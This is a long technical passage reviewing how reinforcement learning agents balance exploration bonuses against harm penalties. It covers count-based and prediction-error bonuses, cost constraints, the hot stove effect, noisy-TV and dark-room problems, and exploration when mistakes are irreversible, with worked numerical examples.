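# Novelty-seeking and safety-seeking in reinforcement learning: exploration bonuses against learned avoidance

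## The two signals and the two ways they fail

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. After each action it receives a number, and over many attempts it shifts towards behaviour that has brought higher numbers. The method works badly where reward is rare, because an agent that has never reached its goal has nothing to learn from. Designers therefore often add an exploration bonus, or intrinsic reward, for reaching states that are new, surprising or informative. They also penalise harm, so that a robot loses points when it hits a wall. The bonus and the penalty often apply to the same states, because an agent has little reason to treat a state as safe before it has been there.

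### A grid with a pit in it

In a simple example, an agent moves around a four-by-four grid, starting in the bottom left corner. The top right corner is the goal, worth +10. The square diagonally next to the starting corner is a pit, worth −10. Reaching either one ends the run, or episode, and the agent starts again from its corner. Every other square is worth 0. On each turn the agent moves one square up, down, left or right, and a move into a wall leaves it where it was.

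The *state* describes the agent's situation, which here is the square it stands on. An *action* is one of the four moves. The *reward* is the number that follows a move, and *task reward* is the part from the environment or the designer. A *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state, possibly with some randomness. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2022) gives these standard definitions and the usual objective, which is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, ten points count as 10 on the first move, 9 on the second and 5.9 on the sixth. The shortest safe route runs along the edge and takes six moves, so the goal is worth 5.9 from the starting corner.

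That figure is a *value*, the discounted reward that an agent can expect from a state if it follows a given policy. The agent has to estimate values from experience, and the estimates spread backwards from where it found reward. Once the agent has stepped into the goal, the square before it gets a value of 10. The square before that later gets 9, the next 8.1, and so on back to the corner. The effect of falling into the pit spreads in the same way. The pit is two moves from the corner and the goal is six, so an agent that moves at random will usually reach the pit first.

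Both exits from the corner border the pit. Suppose that the agent wanders at random and steps from either exit into the pit one time in four. If it has never seen the goal, standing on an exit square is worth −2.5 or worse, and after discounting, leaving the corner is worth −2.25 at best. Pushing against the wall for ever is worth 0. An agent that compares the two numbers stays put. (Many algorithms value a square by the best move available there instead of the average one. They would put the exits at 0, which still gives the agent no reason to leave.)

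### Paying for novelty

A bonus changes the comparison. The usual recipe, as Aubret and colleagues describe it, is a weighted sum:

total reward = task reward + β × bonus

The designer chooses the weight β. The bonus enters the value estimates along with the task reward, so an unfamiliar square raises the value of the squares that lead to it, and the agent can head for it from several moves away.

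The oldest bonuses in the theory count visits:

bonus = 1/√N

where N is the number of times the agent has been in the state, the present visit included. The first visit pays 1, the fourth 0.5, the hundredth 0.1. The square root comes from statistics. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, point out that confidence intervals around what the agent has learned shrink at exactly this rate, so the bonus tracks how unsure the agent still is.

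Plain counting fails in a video game, where hardly any screen appears twice and almost every count is zero. Bellemare and colleagues replaced the count with a *pseudo-count*. They train a model that assigns a probability to each screen, and they record the current screen's probability before (p) and after (p′) the model learns from it. The pseudo-count is p(1 − p′)/(p′ − p). If the probability goes from 1/10 to 2/11, the formula gives 1, the same as the simple count for a screen that had appeared once in ten. A screen that resembles familiar ones gets a high pseudo-count even on its first appearance.

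Prediction error is a different measure of novelty. The agent trains a model to predict the next state from the current state and action, and the bonus is the distance by which the model missed:

bonus = ‖predicted next state − actual next state‖

The idea of rewarding an agent for its prediction errors goes back to Schmidhuber (1991), in *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers*. A bonus computed on raw images would reward every irrelevant flicker, so *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) measures the error on learned image features. A network learns these features by predicting, from two successive states, which action the agent took between them.

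*Random network distillation* keeps prediction error but changes what the agent has to predict. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, take a neural network with random weights and freeze it. A second network learns to reproduce the frozen network's output on the states that the agent visits, and the bonus is the squared error of the copy:

bonus = ‖copy(state) − frozen network(state)‖²

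The copy predicts the frozen network's output well on familiar states and poorly on unfamiliar ones, so the bonus is larger where the agent has been less often. Burda and colleagues list four reasons why a prediction can fail: too little data, randomness in the thing predicted, a model too weak for the job, and training that has not found the best fit. Only the first signals novelty. The frozen network avoids the second because it always gives the same output for the same input, and the designer can avoid the third by making the copy powerful enough to match it. However, the resulting bonus is hard to interpret. *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that nobody can predict how fast it falls with repeated visits, since that depends on how the copy happens to train.

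*Information gain* measures how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs about how the world works:

bonus = KL(beliefs after the observation ‖ beliefs before it)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. *VIME* (Houthooft, Chen and colleagues, 2016) added information gain, measured by this divergence, to the task reward. The exact calculation is generally intractable, so *VIME* approximated it with a neural network that keeps a probability distribution over each of its weights. Information gain is also closely related to counting. Bellemare and colleagues proved that, for their models, it never exceeds one over the pseudo-count N, so it can shrink much faster than 1/√N. They cite Kolter and Ng's result that no bonus capped at a multiple of 1/N can guarantee near-optimal behaviour, because the agent stops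 exploring too early.

Some designers instead reward *empowerment*, the influence of the agent's actions on what it observes next. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025) expresses this as the mutual information between the action and the next state.

### Making harm count

The simplest aversive signal is a *penalty*, a negative reward for entering a harmful state, such as the pit's −10. In *Self-Motivated Development Through Rewards for Predictor Errors / Improvements*, Schmidhuber (2005) likewise treats a robot's pain on bumping into a wall as negative external reward. The designer has to guess how large to make the penalty.

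*Ending the episode* needs no such guess, because the agent loses whatever it would have collected afterwards. This deters only an agent with something to lose, and one that has never seen the goal forfeits no task reward that it knows of. If the bonus stops too, the agent also forfeits all later novelty. Burda and colleagues argue that this could make an agent too averse to risk, since trying a tricky jump towards a secret room would risk every future discovery. They therefore let the bonus continue past "game over" but cut off task reward there. If task reward also continued, an agent could collect something near the start, die on purpose and repeat this indefinitely.

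A *cost constraint* keeps harm in a separate account. The designer counts a cost, say 1 for every fall, and sets a limit d on its expected total. The usual training method introduces a *Lagrange multiplier* λ, which works as a price on harm. The policy maximises

expected reward − λ × (expected cost − d)

and after each round of training the price changes too:

new λ = old λ + α × (expected cost − d), but never below 0

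where α sets the size of the step. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) gives this update, and *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same alternation between improving the policy and adjusting the price. Suppose that the limit is one fall in ten episodes, the agent falls in three out of ten, and α is 5. The price goes up by 1 at every round until the falls come down to the limit. At one fall in twenty it drops by 0.25 a round.

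A designer who uses a penalty chooses its weight and finds out afterwards how much harm results. A constraint lets the designer set the limit on harm directly, and training adjusts the penalty weight λ to meet it. λ can overshoot because it keeps rising for as long as harm exceeds the limit. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) reports that both harm and λ oscillated throughout training in deep reinforcement learning. The limit also applies to the expected total harm, so it permits some falls.

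Caron and colleagues observe that an exploration bonus has the same mathematical form as the cost penalty, since its weight is the Lagrange multiplier on a constraint that the agent explore at least a minimum amount. The agent's combined reward at each step is task reward + β × bonus − λ × cost, where β sets the strength of the incentive to explore and λ the strength of the penalty for harm.

Risk aversion depends on the spread of outcomes instead. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average outcome within the worst given fraction of cases. If the floor of the grid is slippery, the edge route might have five equally likely outcomes. In one, the agent slides into the pit on its second move, for a discounted return of −9. In the others, it reaches the goal after eight moves (4.8), seven moves (5.3) or, in two cases, six moves (5.9 each). The mean is 2.6, but the worst two outcomes average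 −2.1, which is the CVaR at 40 per cent. Staying in the corner always yields 0, so an agent that maximises the mean sets out for the goal, while one that maximises CVaR at 40 per cent stays in the corner. At 60 per cent, the worst three outcomes average about 0.4, so the choice of percentage determines whether the CVaR-maximising agent leaves the corner.

### Where the signals collide

The conflict is clearest in the count bonus. The term 1/√N is large where the visit count N is low, and Bellemare and colleagues note that it covers uncertainty about rewards as well as about where actions lead. A designer can add the term in the hope of finding something good in an unfamiliar state, or subtract it out of caution. Uncertainty about rewards includes uncertainty about harm, so the bonus is largest where the agent knows least about danger, while avoidance steers the agent towards what it already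 knows.

*The Barbados 2018 List of Open Issues in Continual Learning* (Schaul, van Hasselt and colleagues, 2018) lists the trade-off between novelty and the chance of survival as an unsolved problem, and an especially hard one for an agent with a single life and no resets. Schmidhuber (2005) had set the problem aside, assuming that building a model of the world is a good thing and choosing not to worry that "curiosity may kill the cat."

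The agent in the corner has visited it 99 times and the square on its right three times. Another turn in the corner gives a bonus of 0.1β, and a step to the right gives 0.5β. Looking one step ahead, the agent values leaving at 0.5β − 2.25 and staying at 0.1β, so it leaves only if β is above about 5.6. Each fall into the pit carries a penalty of 10, and the Nth fall gives a bonus of β/√N. The penalty outweighs the bonus on every fall if β is below 10, but with β at 50 the bonus is larger for the first 24 falls. Between 5.6 and 10, the agent explores and gains nothing by falling, but only somebody who already knew the grid could have worked out that range.

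*Freezing* occurs when avoidance outweighs novelty-seeking, and the agent settles into a small set of familiar, unpunished states although it could reach better ones. The agent may be calculating correctly, since staying in the corner is better than stumbling about beside a pit. But staying there produces no new evidence, so nothing corrects the agent's estimate of the way out if that estimate is too low. When early bad luck produced the low estimate, this is called the hot stove effect.

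In the opposite failure, *never settling*, the agent keeps chasing novelty or switching between policies without converging on good behaviour. Caron and colleagues warn that a persistent bonus permanently changes what the agent maximises, so the best policy for the sum of reward and bonus may be a poor one for the task. The agent also keeps risking unfamiliar states, any of which may be a trap, meaning a state from which it cannot recover.

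The *noisy-TV problem* is a special case of never settling. If one square of the grid has a television showing static, an agent rewarded for errors in predicting the next image stays in front of the screen, because watching never improves its predictions and the bonus never runs out. Schmidhuber identified this weakness in follow-up work in 1991 and proposed rewarding improvements in prediction instead of errors. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) explains that this change makes the reward for unlearnable noise fade as training proceeds.

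The *dark-room problem* arises when an agent is rewarded for predictability. Such an agent minimises *surprise*, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that its model gave to an observation. *The free energy principle for action and perception* (2017) cautions that this is distinct from the feeling of surprise. An observation with a probability of one half has a surprise of 0.69, and one with a probability of 1 in 100 has a surprise of 4.6. An agent that minimises surprise has no reason to leave a dark room where nothing happens. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) extends this concern to reward in general, since an agent that has found a highly rewarding state also has no reason to leave it.

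Defenders of surprise minimisation as a theory of living things reply that the objection misunderstands what "surprise" means. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* argues that surprise depends on the model, so an animal that has evolved to expect food and water would find a long stay in the dark very surprising. This reply is reasonable for animals, but an artificial agent has to get such expectations from its designer or from training, and an agent that has learned to expect darkness still has no reason to leave the dark.

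## Theory: why bad first experiences last and some bonuses never fade

On the grid, the agent had to find a route as well as judge the danger. A single room isolates the judgement. On each turn an agent either stays outside, for a payoff of 0, or enters. An entry into a good room pays +1 with probability 0.8 and −2 with probability 0.2, which averages +0.4. In a bad room the two probabilities are swapped and the average is −1.4. The agent does not know which kind of room it faces. It always makes the first entry, and afterwards it enters whenever

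average past payoff + b/√N > 0

where N is the number of entries it has already made and b is the size of the exploration bonus.

Suppose every entry so far has gone badly, with an average payoff of −2. The table shows the sum that the agent compares with 0.

| Bad entries so far | b = 1 | b = 3 | Constant bonus of 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 + 1 = −1 | −2 + 3 = +1 | +0.5 |
| 2 | (already stopped) | −2 + 2.12 = +0.12 | +0.5 |
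| 3 | (already stopped) | −2 + 1.73 = −0.27 | +0.5 |

With b = 1, one bad entry is enough to stop the agent. In the good room, 20 per cent of agents have a bad first entry and never go back. With b = 3, stopping takes three bad entries in a row at the start, which has a probability of 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent.

A few agents stop later. With b = 1, a good entry followed by two bad ones leaves an agent with an average of −1 and a bonus of 0.58, and another 3.2 per cent of agents stop at this point. By the fourth entry 28 per cent have stopped, and the total levels off at just under a third. With b = 3 the total stays under 2 per cent.

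The larger bonus leads to greater losses in the bad room. With b = 1, 80 per cent of agents leave for good after one entry, having lost 2. With b = 3, 51 per cent (0.8³) leave after three entries, having lost 6, and the rest continue for longer. On average, agents enter the bad room about 1.5 times and lose 2.2 with b = 1, and enter about five times and lose 7 with b = 3. If good and bad rooms are equally common, the larger bonus takes roughly forty turns to yield more total reward than the smaller one. A designer who expects fewer turns should prefer the smaller bonus, even though it freezes far more agents.

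With the constant bonus, the agent never stops in either room, because no run of bad luck can bring the average below −2. This is ideal in the good room, but in the bad room the agent loses 1.4 a turn forever.

### The hot stove effect

The good room's true value is +0.4, but an agent whose first entry goes badly estimates it at −2, and one whose first entry goes well estimates it at +1. The agent with the high estimate keeps entering, so its average drifts down to the true value, while the agent with the low estimate stays outside and its error remains. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) named this asymmetry the hot stove effect. The paper is about organisations, and it offers the effect as an alternative to explaining caution by temperament. Any process that repeats what has succeeded will be biased against options that at first look worse than they are, and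 risky and novel options are especially likely to look that way.

Denrell and March also found that the bias shrinks when learning is slower, less precise or less reliably remembered. A forgetful agent may go back to the room, but it may also go back to a bad one. They note that protecting a learner from rejecting good options too early makes it more likely to persist with poor ones. Choosing b involves the same trade-off.

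*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) drops the original theory's assumption that a learner with a bad impression stops sampling altogether. In Denrell's model, the learner averages k samples of an option and then takes n more, where n is at least one and is larger when the first average was higher. The final estimate is the plain average of all the samples. Denrell proves that, for any distribution of payoffs, the expected value of this estimate is below the option's true mean payoff.

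The reason is in the weights. The first batch makes up k/(k + n) of the final average. After a promising start n is large and the first batch counts for little, while after a poor start n is small and it counts for a lot. In symbols,

expected final average = true mean + Cov(first average, k/(k + n))

and the covariance is negative because the weight falls as the first average rises.

In Denrell's illustration, payoffs have a true mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the learner starts with two samples. The learner takes ten more if their average is positive and one more if it is negative. In expectation, a first average of +1 shrinks to 2/12, or about 0.17, but a first average of −1 shrinks only to −2/3, or about −0.67. Across all possible starts, the mean final average is −0.141, and 58.7 per cent of learners end up with an average below zero. If the standard deviation of the payoffs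 is five times as large, so is the bias.

This learner has no built-in pessimism. It never avoids the option, and it computes its averages correctly. Denrell shows that giving more weight to recent payoffs does not remove the bias either.

A *Bayesian* learner, which starts with a probability distribution over possible means and updates it by the rules of probability, does better. Its beliefs are unbiased when averaged over many learners facing options drawn from that distribution. But if the payoffs and the starting distribution are both normal, most of these learners still end up with estimates below the starting distribution's average. In Denrell's simulations, 53 per cent did so with modest noise and 58 per cent with more. Most of these estimates are only slightly low, and a smaller number of estimates further above the average balance them out.

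The error is permanent only if avoidance is total. Denrell points out that the bias disappears as samples accumulate, so an agent that keeps sampling a little will recover in time. If the frozen agents outside the good room entered at random on one turn in a hundred, they would wait a hundred turns on average for their next piece of evidence, so their recovery would be slow.

### When giving up is optimal

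*Rationally Biased Learning* (De Lara, 2017) considers a walker who returns to camp and sees the grass moving. Crossing the grass is quick, but there may be a snake in it whose bite is painful though not lethal. A detour lowers the payoff by a known amount and reveals nothing about snakes. The walker faces this choice repeatedly, does not know how often there is a snake, and maximises expected discounted payoff with Bayesian beliefs.

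The best strategy for this problem uses a number called the *Gittins index*. The index gives the worth of the risky option per turn, including the worth of what the walker may learn from trying it. The walker crosses the grass if the index is above the sure payoff of the detour, and otherwise takes the detour. Two consequences follow:

- The walker switches at most once. On the detour nothing new comes in, so the beliefs stay the same, the index stays the same, and the comparison comes out the same way on every later turn.
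- The switch can only follow a bad outcome, because a good one never lowers the index.

De Lara also shows which way the walker errs after stopping. Crossing is worthwhile if the probability of a bad outcome is below a critical level, which for the room is 1/3 (at that level an entry averages 0). The index is never lower than the expected payoff of a single try. An agent that has stopped must therefore expect a single try to pay no more than staying out, which means that it puts the probability of a bad outcome at 1/3 or above. In the good room the true figure is 1/5. Any optimal agent that gives up there has overestimated the danger. (De Lara proves this for beliefs in the form of a beta distribution, a standard choice for an unknown probability.)

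The two rooms show how much freezing is optimal. Suppose the agent knows the payoffs and starts with even odds that the room is good. One bad entry cuts the chance of a good room to 1 in 5. The agent could then keep entering until bad outcomes outnumber good ones, counting only the new entries. With a discount factor of 0.9, this plan is worth 3.15 in a good room and −2.10 in a bad one, for an expected value of 0.2 × 3.15 − 0.8 × 2.10 = −1.05. Longer plans do worse. The agent therefore gives up as soon as bad outcomes lead by one, and exactly a quarter of agents in the good room eventually do so.

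With a discount factor of 0.99, the same plan is worth about 30 in a good room and −2.3 in a bad one. Its expected value is now about +4.2, so the agent tries again. It gives up only when bad outcomes outnumber good ones by two. In the good room, this happens to one agent in sixteen.

So an agent that freezes in the good room may be following the best available strategy, and freezing alone doesn't show a fault. To find one, an observer has to compare how often agents freeze with the rate that would be optimal for their horizon and starting beliefs. At a discount factor of 0.9, just under a third of agents freeze under the b = 1 rule, while the optimal rate is a quarter. At 0.99, about five times as many freeze as is optimal. De Lara's argument also depends on the world staying the same. If bad rooms sometimes turned good, an occasional second look could be worthwhile.

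### A bonus that grows while the agent stays away

The bonus b/√N depends only on past entries, so it stands still while the agent is outside. *Upper confidence bound* algorithms, a standard family of methods for choosing between uncertain options, let the bonus grow with time:

bonus = b × √(ln t / N)

where t is the number of the current turn. An agent with one bad entry behind it needs a bonus above 2 to go back. With b = 1 that requires ln t > 4, which first holds on turn 55. If the second entry also goes badly, it returns when ln t > 8, on turn 2,981, and after a third it returns on turn 162,755. However bad the record, the logarithm eventually outgrows it, so the agent never abandons the room for good.

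*Bandit Social Learning* (2023) gives the matching negative result for many agents who choose in turn between two options, each seeing the results of earlier agents. A parameter η sets how much benefit of the doubt they may give an option. If η stays constant however long the process runs, all but a few agents choose the worse option, which the paper calls a "stark learning failure". A fixed b in the room example corresponds to a fixed η.

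The agent keeps returning to the bad room for ever, but its total loss grows slowly. The average there settles near −1.4, so the agent enters only when b²(ln t)/N is above 1.4². By turn t it has entered about b²(ln t)/1.96 times and lost about b²(ln t)/1.4. With b = 1, that is about seven entries and a loss of 10 in the first million turns, and less than one more entry in the next million.

But b = 1 is too small for the good room. One agent in five waits until turn 55, one in 25 until turn 2,981 and one in 125 until turn 162,755. Each wait is about 55 times as long as the one before but only five times rarer, so the average time lost grows without limit as longer runs of bad luck are included. With b = 2, an agent returns at turn 3 after one bad entry, turn 8 after two and turn 21 after three, and the average stays small. Quadrupling b² also quadruples entries and losses in the bad room,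 to about 28 entries and a loss of 40 in the first million turns.

All of this assumes that the agent survives each visit. If entering the bad room could be fatal, a rule that guarantees endless returns would eventually kill the agent.

### Why noise attracts in proportion to its exponential

*Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise* (Fickinger, Jaques and colleagues, 2021) gives the exact amount of time that an idealised agent seeking unpredictable observations will spend in front of a noisy television. The result motivates the paper's new algorithm. The agent cannot see the state directly. It sees an observation that the state produces, possibly at random, and it seeks the widest possible variety of observations.

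*Entropy* measures this variety. It is the average surprise of a random draw, and for M equally likely pictures it equals ln M. Let μ(s) be the share of time that the agent spends in state s, and h(s) the entropy of the observations that s produces. Fickinger and colleagues assume that no two states ever produce the same observation. Each picture then identifies its state, and the total entropy splits into two parts:

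entropy of observations = Σ μ(s) h(s) + entropy of μ

The first part is the average noise of the places the agent visits. The second is how evenly it spreads its visits, which a designer who wants exploration would like to maximise.

To maximise the sum while the shares add up to 1, take the derivative with respect to each μ(s) and set it equal to a common constant ν, the Lagrange multiplier for that constraint:

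h(s) − ln μ(s) − 1 = ν

It follows that ln μ(s) equals h(s) plus a constant, and therefore

μ(s) = e^h(s) / (sum of e^h over all states)

Suppose a grid has 15 quiet squares, each of which always shows one fixed picture, and one square with a television that shows 256 pictures at random. A quiet square has h = 0 and e^h = 1, while the television has h = ln 256 and e^h = 256. The agent sees every picture equally often, so it spends 256/271 of its time, or 94 per cent, in front of the television. A screen of only a hundred black-or-white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible pictures and would take up practically all of the agent's time.

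A penalty can offset the television's attraction. Suppose the designer weights the entropy by β and subtracts a penalty c from the reward for each turn in front of the television. The same derivation gives the television a share proportional to e^(h − c/β), so a penalty of β × ln 256, or about 5.5β, makes it no more attractive than a quiet square. The penalty has to stay in place because h does not fall as the agent becomes familiar with the television.

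The formula assumes that the agent can divide its time among states as it likes, but a real agent has to move between them. Fickinger and colleagues also apply the formula to random network distillation, which does not literally maximise the entropy of observations. So the exponential is best read as describing the direction of the pull and how steeply it rises with noise.

### An alarm, a display and a definition of exploration

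In the television example the wasted time is obvious. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) ask more generally which bonuses lead an agent to the most informative experience available if it maximises them perfectly.

They test several bonuses in one small environment. A machine has an alarm that will either ring once, after an unknown delay, or never ring. The agent's first action permanently selects one of two modes. In inspection mode, the agent learns at once whether the alarm will ever ring, and the display then stays dark. In play mode, the agent does not get this information at the start, but the display stays on and shows a digit and a randomly chosen colour after each button press. The agent already knows the rule behind the display, so it learns nothing from watching it. The agent can observe the alarm in both modes.

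#### Comparing records

Viteri and colleagues argue that inspection is the better exploration, using a criterion that does not depend on any particular bonus. Policy A explores at least as well as policy B if someone with a long enough record of A's experience could produce fake records of B's, with the right statistics in every possible world, without knowing which world is the actual one. If the reverse is impossible, A is strictly better. They measure the error in the fake records by the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between any event's probability under the fake records and its probability under the real ones, and use the world where this distance is greatest.

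An inspecting agent's record passes because the forger can copy the alarm observations, follow B's rule for pressing buttons, and toss coins to fill in the display. A playing agent's record fails because, after any finite silence, it looks the same whether the alarm will ring later or never. The forger has to invent a startup report and must write "it will ring" with the same probability q in both worlds. The error is q in one world and 1 − q in the other, so it is at least 1/2 in the worse one. A policy that inspects with probability s has an error of (1 − s)/2, however long it collects data.

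#### Which agents choose the display

An agent rewarded with the count-based bonus skips inspection if its score is summed over 64 or more steps. Viteri and colleagues use a pseudo-count bonus of 1/√(N + 1), where N is the number of times the agent has already seen the same label. After inspection, nearly every observation is a zero, and 10,000 repetitions of one label give a total bonus of about 200. If the agent plays instead and keeps pressing one of the buttons, it can split the same number of steps among three labels in the proportions 2:1:1, for a total of about 340. The bonus for each label still fades, but more slowly when the visits are split among more labels. This difference is enough to make the agent skip inspection, a choice it makes once and cannot revise.

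*An agent rewarded for surprise* also chooses the display, whatever its discount factor, because the random colour gives it one bit of surprise every second step, forever.

*Empowerment* gives the same result for another reason. A button press changes the digit on a live display but does nothing to a dark one, so only an agent that is playing can influence what it sees.

*An agent rewarded for information gain* inspects at every discount factor below 1. So do agents rewarded by three other measures of how far their beliefs move, but two of these measures fail in another case, which has four unknown bits. One option reveals all four bits at once, and the other reveals three of them one at a time and never the fourth. If the bonus is the total absolute change in the probabilities of the sixteen possible worlds, the full revelation gives a bonus of 15/16 + 15/16 = 1.875. Each single bit moves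 half of the probability from one set of worlds to another and gives a bonus of 1, so the three together give 3, and the agent prefers the option that teaches it less. Information gain ranks the options correctly, with 4 bits for the first and 3 for the second.

#### When a bonus succeeds

Viteri and colleagues prove that a belief-based bonus rewards every strict improvement in exploration under these conditions:

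- There are finitely many possible worlds, and the agent gives each of them some probability at the start.
- The agent counts the whole undiscounted total.
- The expected total equals the expected change in a single score of the agent's beliefs, and that score is continuous and strictly convex (roughly, any evidence that can change the beliefs raises the expected score).

Information gain meets the last condition because its total is the same however the evidence arrives. The total absolute change can depend on how the evidence arrives, which is why splitting the evidence increased it. If at least one policy explores completely, meaning it passes the forgery test against every other policy, then the policies with the highest score are exactly the ones that explore completely.

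The alarm has infinitely many possible delays, so the theorem does not cover it. The expected undiscounted information gain is 2 bits whether or not the agent inspects, because an agent that keeps listening eventually learns almost everything on average. With discounting, inspecting is better only because the agent gets the information sooner.

How badly the agent does depends heavily on whether it is judged by the worst possible world or by an average. Under the starting beliefs that Viteri and colleagues assign, an agent that has gone ten ticks without hearing the alarm gives a later ring a probability of 1 in 1,025. Its record on the startup question is still as poor as a coin toss by the worst-case standard, but it has nearly caught up by an ordinary average. The alarm example proves that an agent may choose an activity that teaches it nothing over an answer available without penalty,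 but that choice does much harm only if one cares about very late alarms.

The paper also constructs a score that works for any set of worlds by adding up the forgery errors directly. No general algorithm can compute this score, so it is a reference point more than a method. A small numerical study compared finite versions of the idea with existing bonuses on 22 sets of worlds. A policy chosen to minimise the average forgery error beat one chosen by a belief-based bonus (the sum of squared changes in probability) in 18 sets, tied in two and lost in two. But the researchers designed the comparison after inspecting the cases, and an earlier benchmark had produced no wins. The study involved no learning from experience. The paper dates from October 2026 and credits AI systems with contributing to the proofs, so independent checking would be valuable.

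Nothing in the alarm environment can hurt the agent. A bonus that passes the test leads the agent to the most informative policy, which in a dangerous environment may well be a harmful one, such as walking into a pit to find out how deep it is.

### What changes when experience carries over

The hot stove effect and De Lara's single switch both depend on the agent learning nothing about the room while it stays outside. Most reinforcement learning agents generalise, meaning that experience in one state changes their estimates for others. An agent that has seen many rooms may therefore be able to judge a new one from the doorway.

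Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, determine when this is enough without a bonus. Their greedy agent starts with a list of possible theories that includes the true one. On every turn, it picks the theory that best fits its data so far and takes the best action according to that theory. The outcome depends on whether the list contains a *decoy*, a false theory under which an inferior action looks best and which correctly predicts that action's payoff. The agent can follow a decoy forever without seeing anything that contradicts it.

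The theory "this is a bad room" is a decoy for an agent outside a good room. An agent that believes it stays out, expects a payoff of 0, and gets 0. If waiting instead paid an average of 0.1 outside a good room and 0 outside a bad one, and the agent knew this, a pessimistic agent would learn which room it was by waiting and correct its belief without taking any risk.

Slivkins and colleagues prove that without a decoy, the greedy agent's total loss, compared with always acting optimally, grows only logarithmically with time. With a decoy and one initial sample of each action, the agent has a positive probability of getting stuck permanently. That probability may be very small, and their general bound on it is loose. They also stress that the favourable cases are easy, and that almost any sensible algorithm would succeed in them.

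Decoys are common in the standard problems where the agent faces the same set of options on every turn, including those in which payoffs depend linearly on known features. The greedy agent fails in almost all instances of these problems. It can do well when circumstances vary from turn to turn and payoffs are linear in the features, because an action that looks poor in one setting may look best in another, so the agent tries it and gets evidence about it without deliberately exploring. If circumstances vary too little, or payoffs are known only to change smoothly, the greedy agent may still get stuck.

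These results assume that the agent has a correct list of theories. A neural network has no such guarantee, and its generalisation can spread an error as easily as correct it. After one bad entry through a red door, the network may lower the estimated value of every red door in the building, so the agent avoids rooms it has never tried.

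## Theory: exploration when mistakes cannot be undone

An agent that avoids a good state can still enter it later, but nothing it learns will get it out of a trap. Most guarantees in reinforcement learning assume either that there are no traps or that the agent can restart after falling into one.

### Ergodicity and resets

The usual assumption is *ergodicity*, which means that the agent can get from any state to any other by following a suitable policy. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, describe this informally as "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". *Model-free Reinforcement Learning in Infinite-horizon Average-reward Markov Decision Processes* (2019) uses a stricter textbook definition, under which the agent keeps visiting every state whatever fixed policy it follows. The four-by-four grid meets only the looser definition. A fall into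 the pit sends the agent back to its corner, but an agent that always pushes against the wall never leaves its square.

If the environment is ergodic, an exploration bonus cannot do lasting damage. Each bad visit loses the agent a limited amount of reward, so it can try everything, work out what is best and make up the loss if it runs long enough. Moldovan and Abbeel complain that researchers present ergodicity as a harmless technicality although it rarely holds in practical problems. For example, a robot helicopter learning to fly cannot recover from a crash on its own.

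Other guarantees assume that someone resets the agent to its starting point after each episode, so a fatal mistake ruins at most one episode. In a third group, the agent is judged against the best policy from its current state, so a trap no longer counts against it once it is inside. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, points out that algorithms with guarantees for a wide enough range of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

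*REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) gives some experimental evidence of how much resets matter. As a hazard became harder to escape, more and more of the agents trained without resets got stuck in it, including those trained by methods designed for safety. Agents with resets kept learning steadily. Some of the methods that failed had trained a policy to return the agent to the start, but this worked only where the agent was still strong enough to pull itself free.

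### Two unlabelled doors

Suppose an agent stands in a corridor with two identical doors. One leads to a room that gives a reward of 1 every turn forever. The other kills the agent, which then gets 0 every turn. Staying in the corridor earns a reward of 0.2 a turn. The agent knows all of this except which door is which.

*Regret* is the reward an agent misses compared with the best policy for its environment. Over T turns, an agent that knew which door to open would collect T. An agent that never opens either door has a regret of 0.8T. One that tosses a coin to choose a door on the first turn has a regret of 0 or T with equal probability, which averages T/2.

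No other rule guarantees regret below T/2. If an agent waits k turns and then opens a door, its regret is 0.8k in the world where that door is safe and 0.8k + (T − k) in the world where it is fatal. These add up to T + 0.6k, which is at least T, so the regret is at least T/2 in one of the worlds. Randomising does not help, because the two regrets add up to at least T for every choice the agent might make.

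Learning theorists usually ask for *sublinear* regret, meaning that the average loss per turn shrinks towards zero as T grows. Here the average loss stays at half a point or more in one of the worlds, however long the agent lives. Kosoy makes the argument with a similar pair of mirror-image environments, and Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. The only informative experiment may kill the agent, so more time or a better bonus cannot solve the problem, and the missing knowledge has to come from a source other than the agent's own exploration.

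### Why the agent must try everything

Sublinear regret is a demanding goal because regret counts every loss from the first turn onwards. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) examines a less demanding goal, asymptotic optimality. An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every computable environment, the value of its policy approaches the best value attainable from its current position with probability 1. The weak version requires this only on average over time. A computable environment is one whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. It may have infinitely many states and may never repeat itself.

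Past mistakes don't count under this goal. An agent in a trap where every action gives a reward of 0 is already acting optimally. Even so, Cohen and colleagues prove that pursuing the goal ends badly for the agent. Rewards in their setting lie between 0 and 1. Their one assumption about the true environment, which they call *No Heaven*, is that no course of action leads to near-maximal rewards forever.

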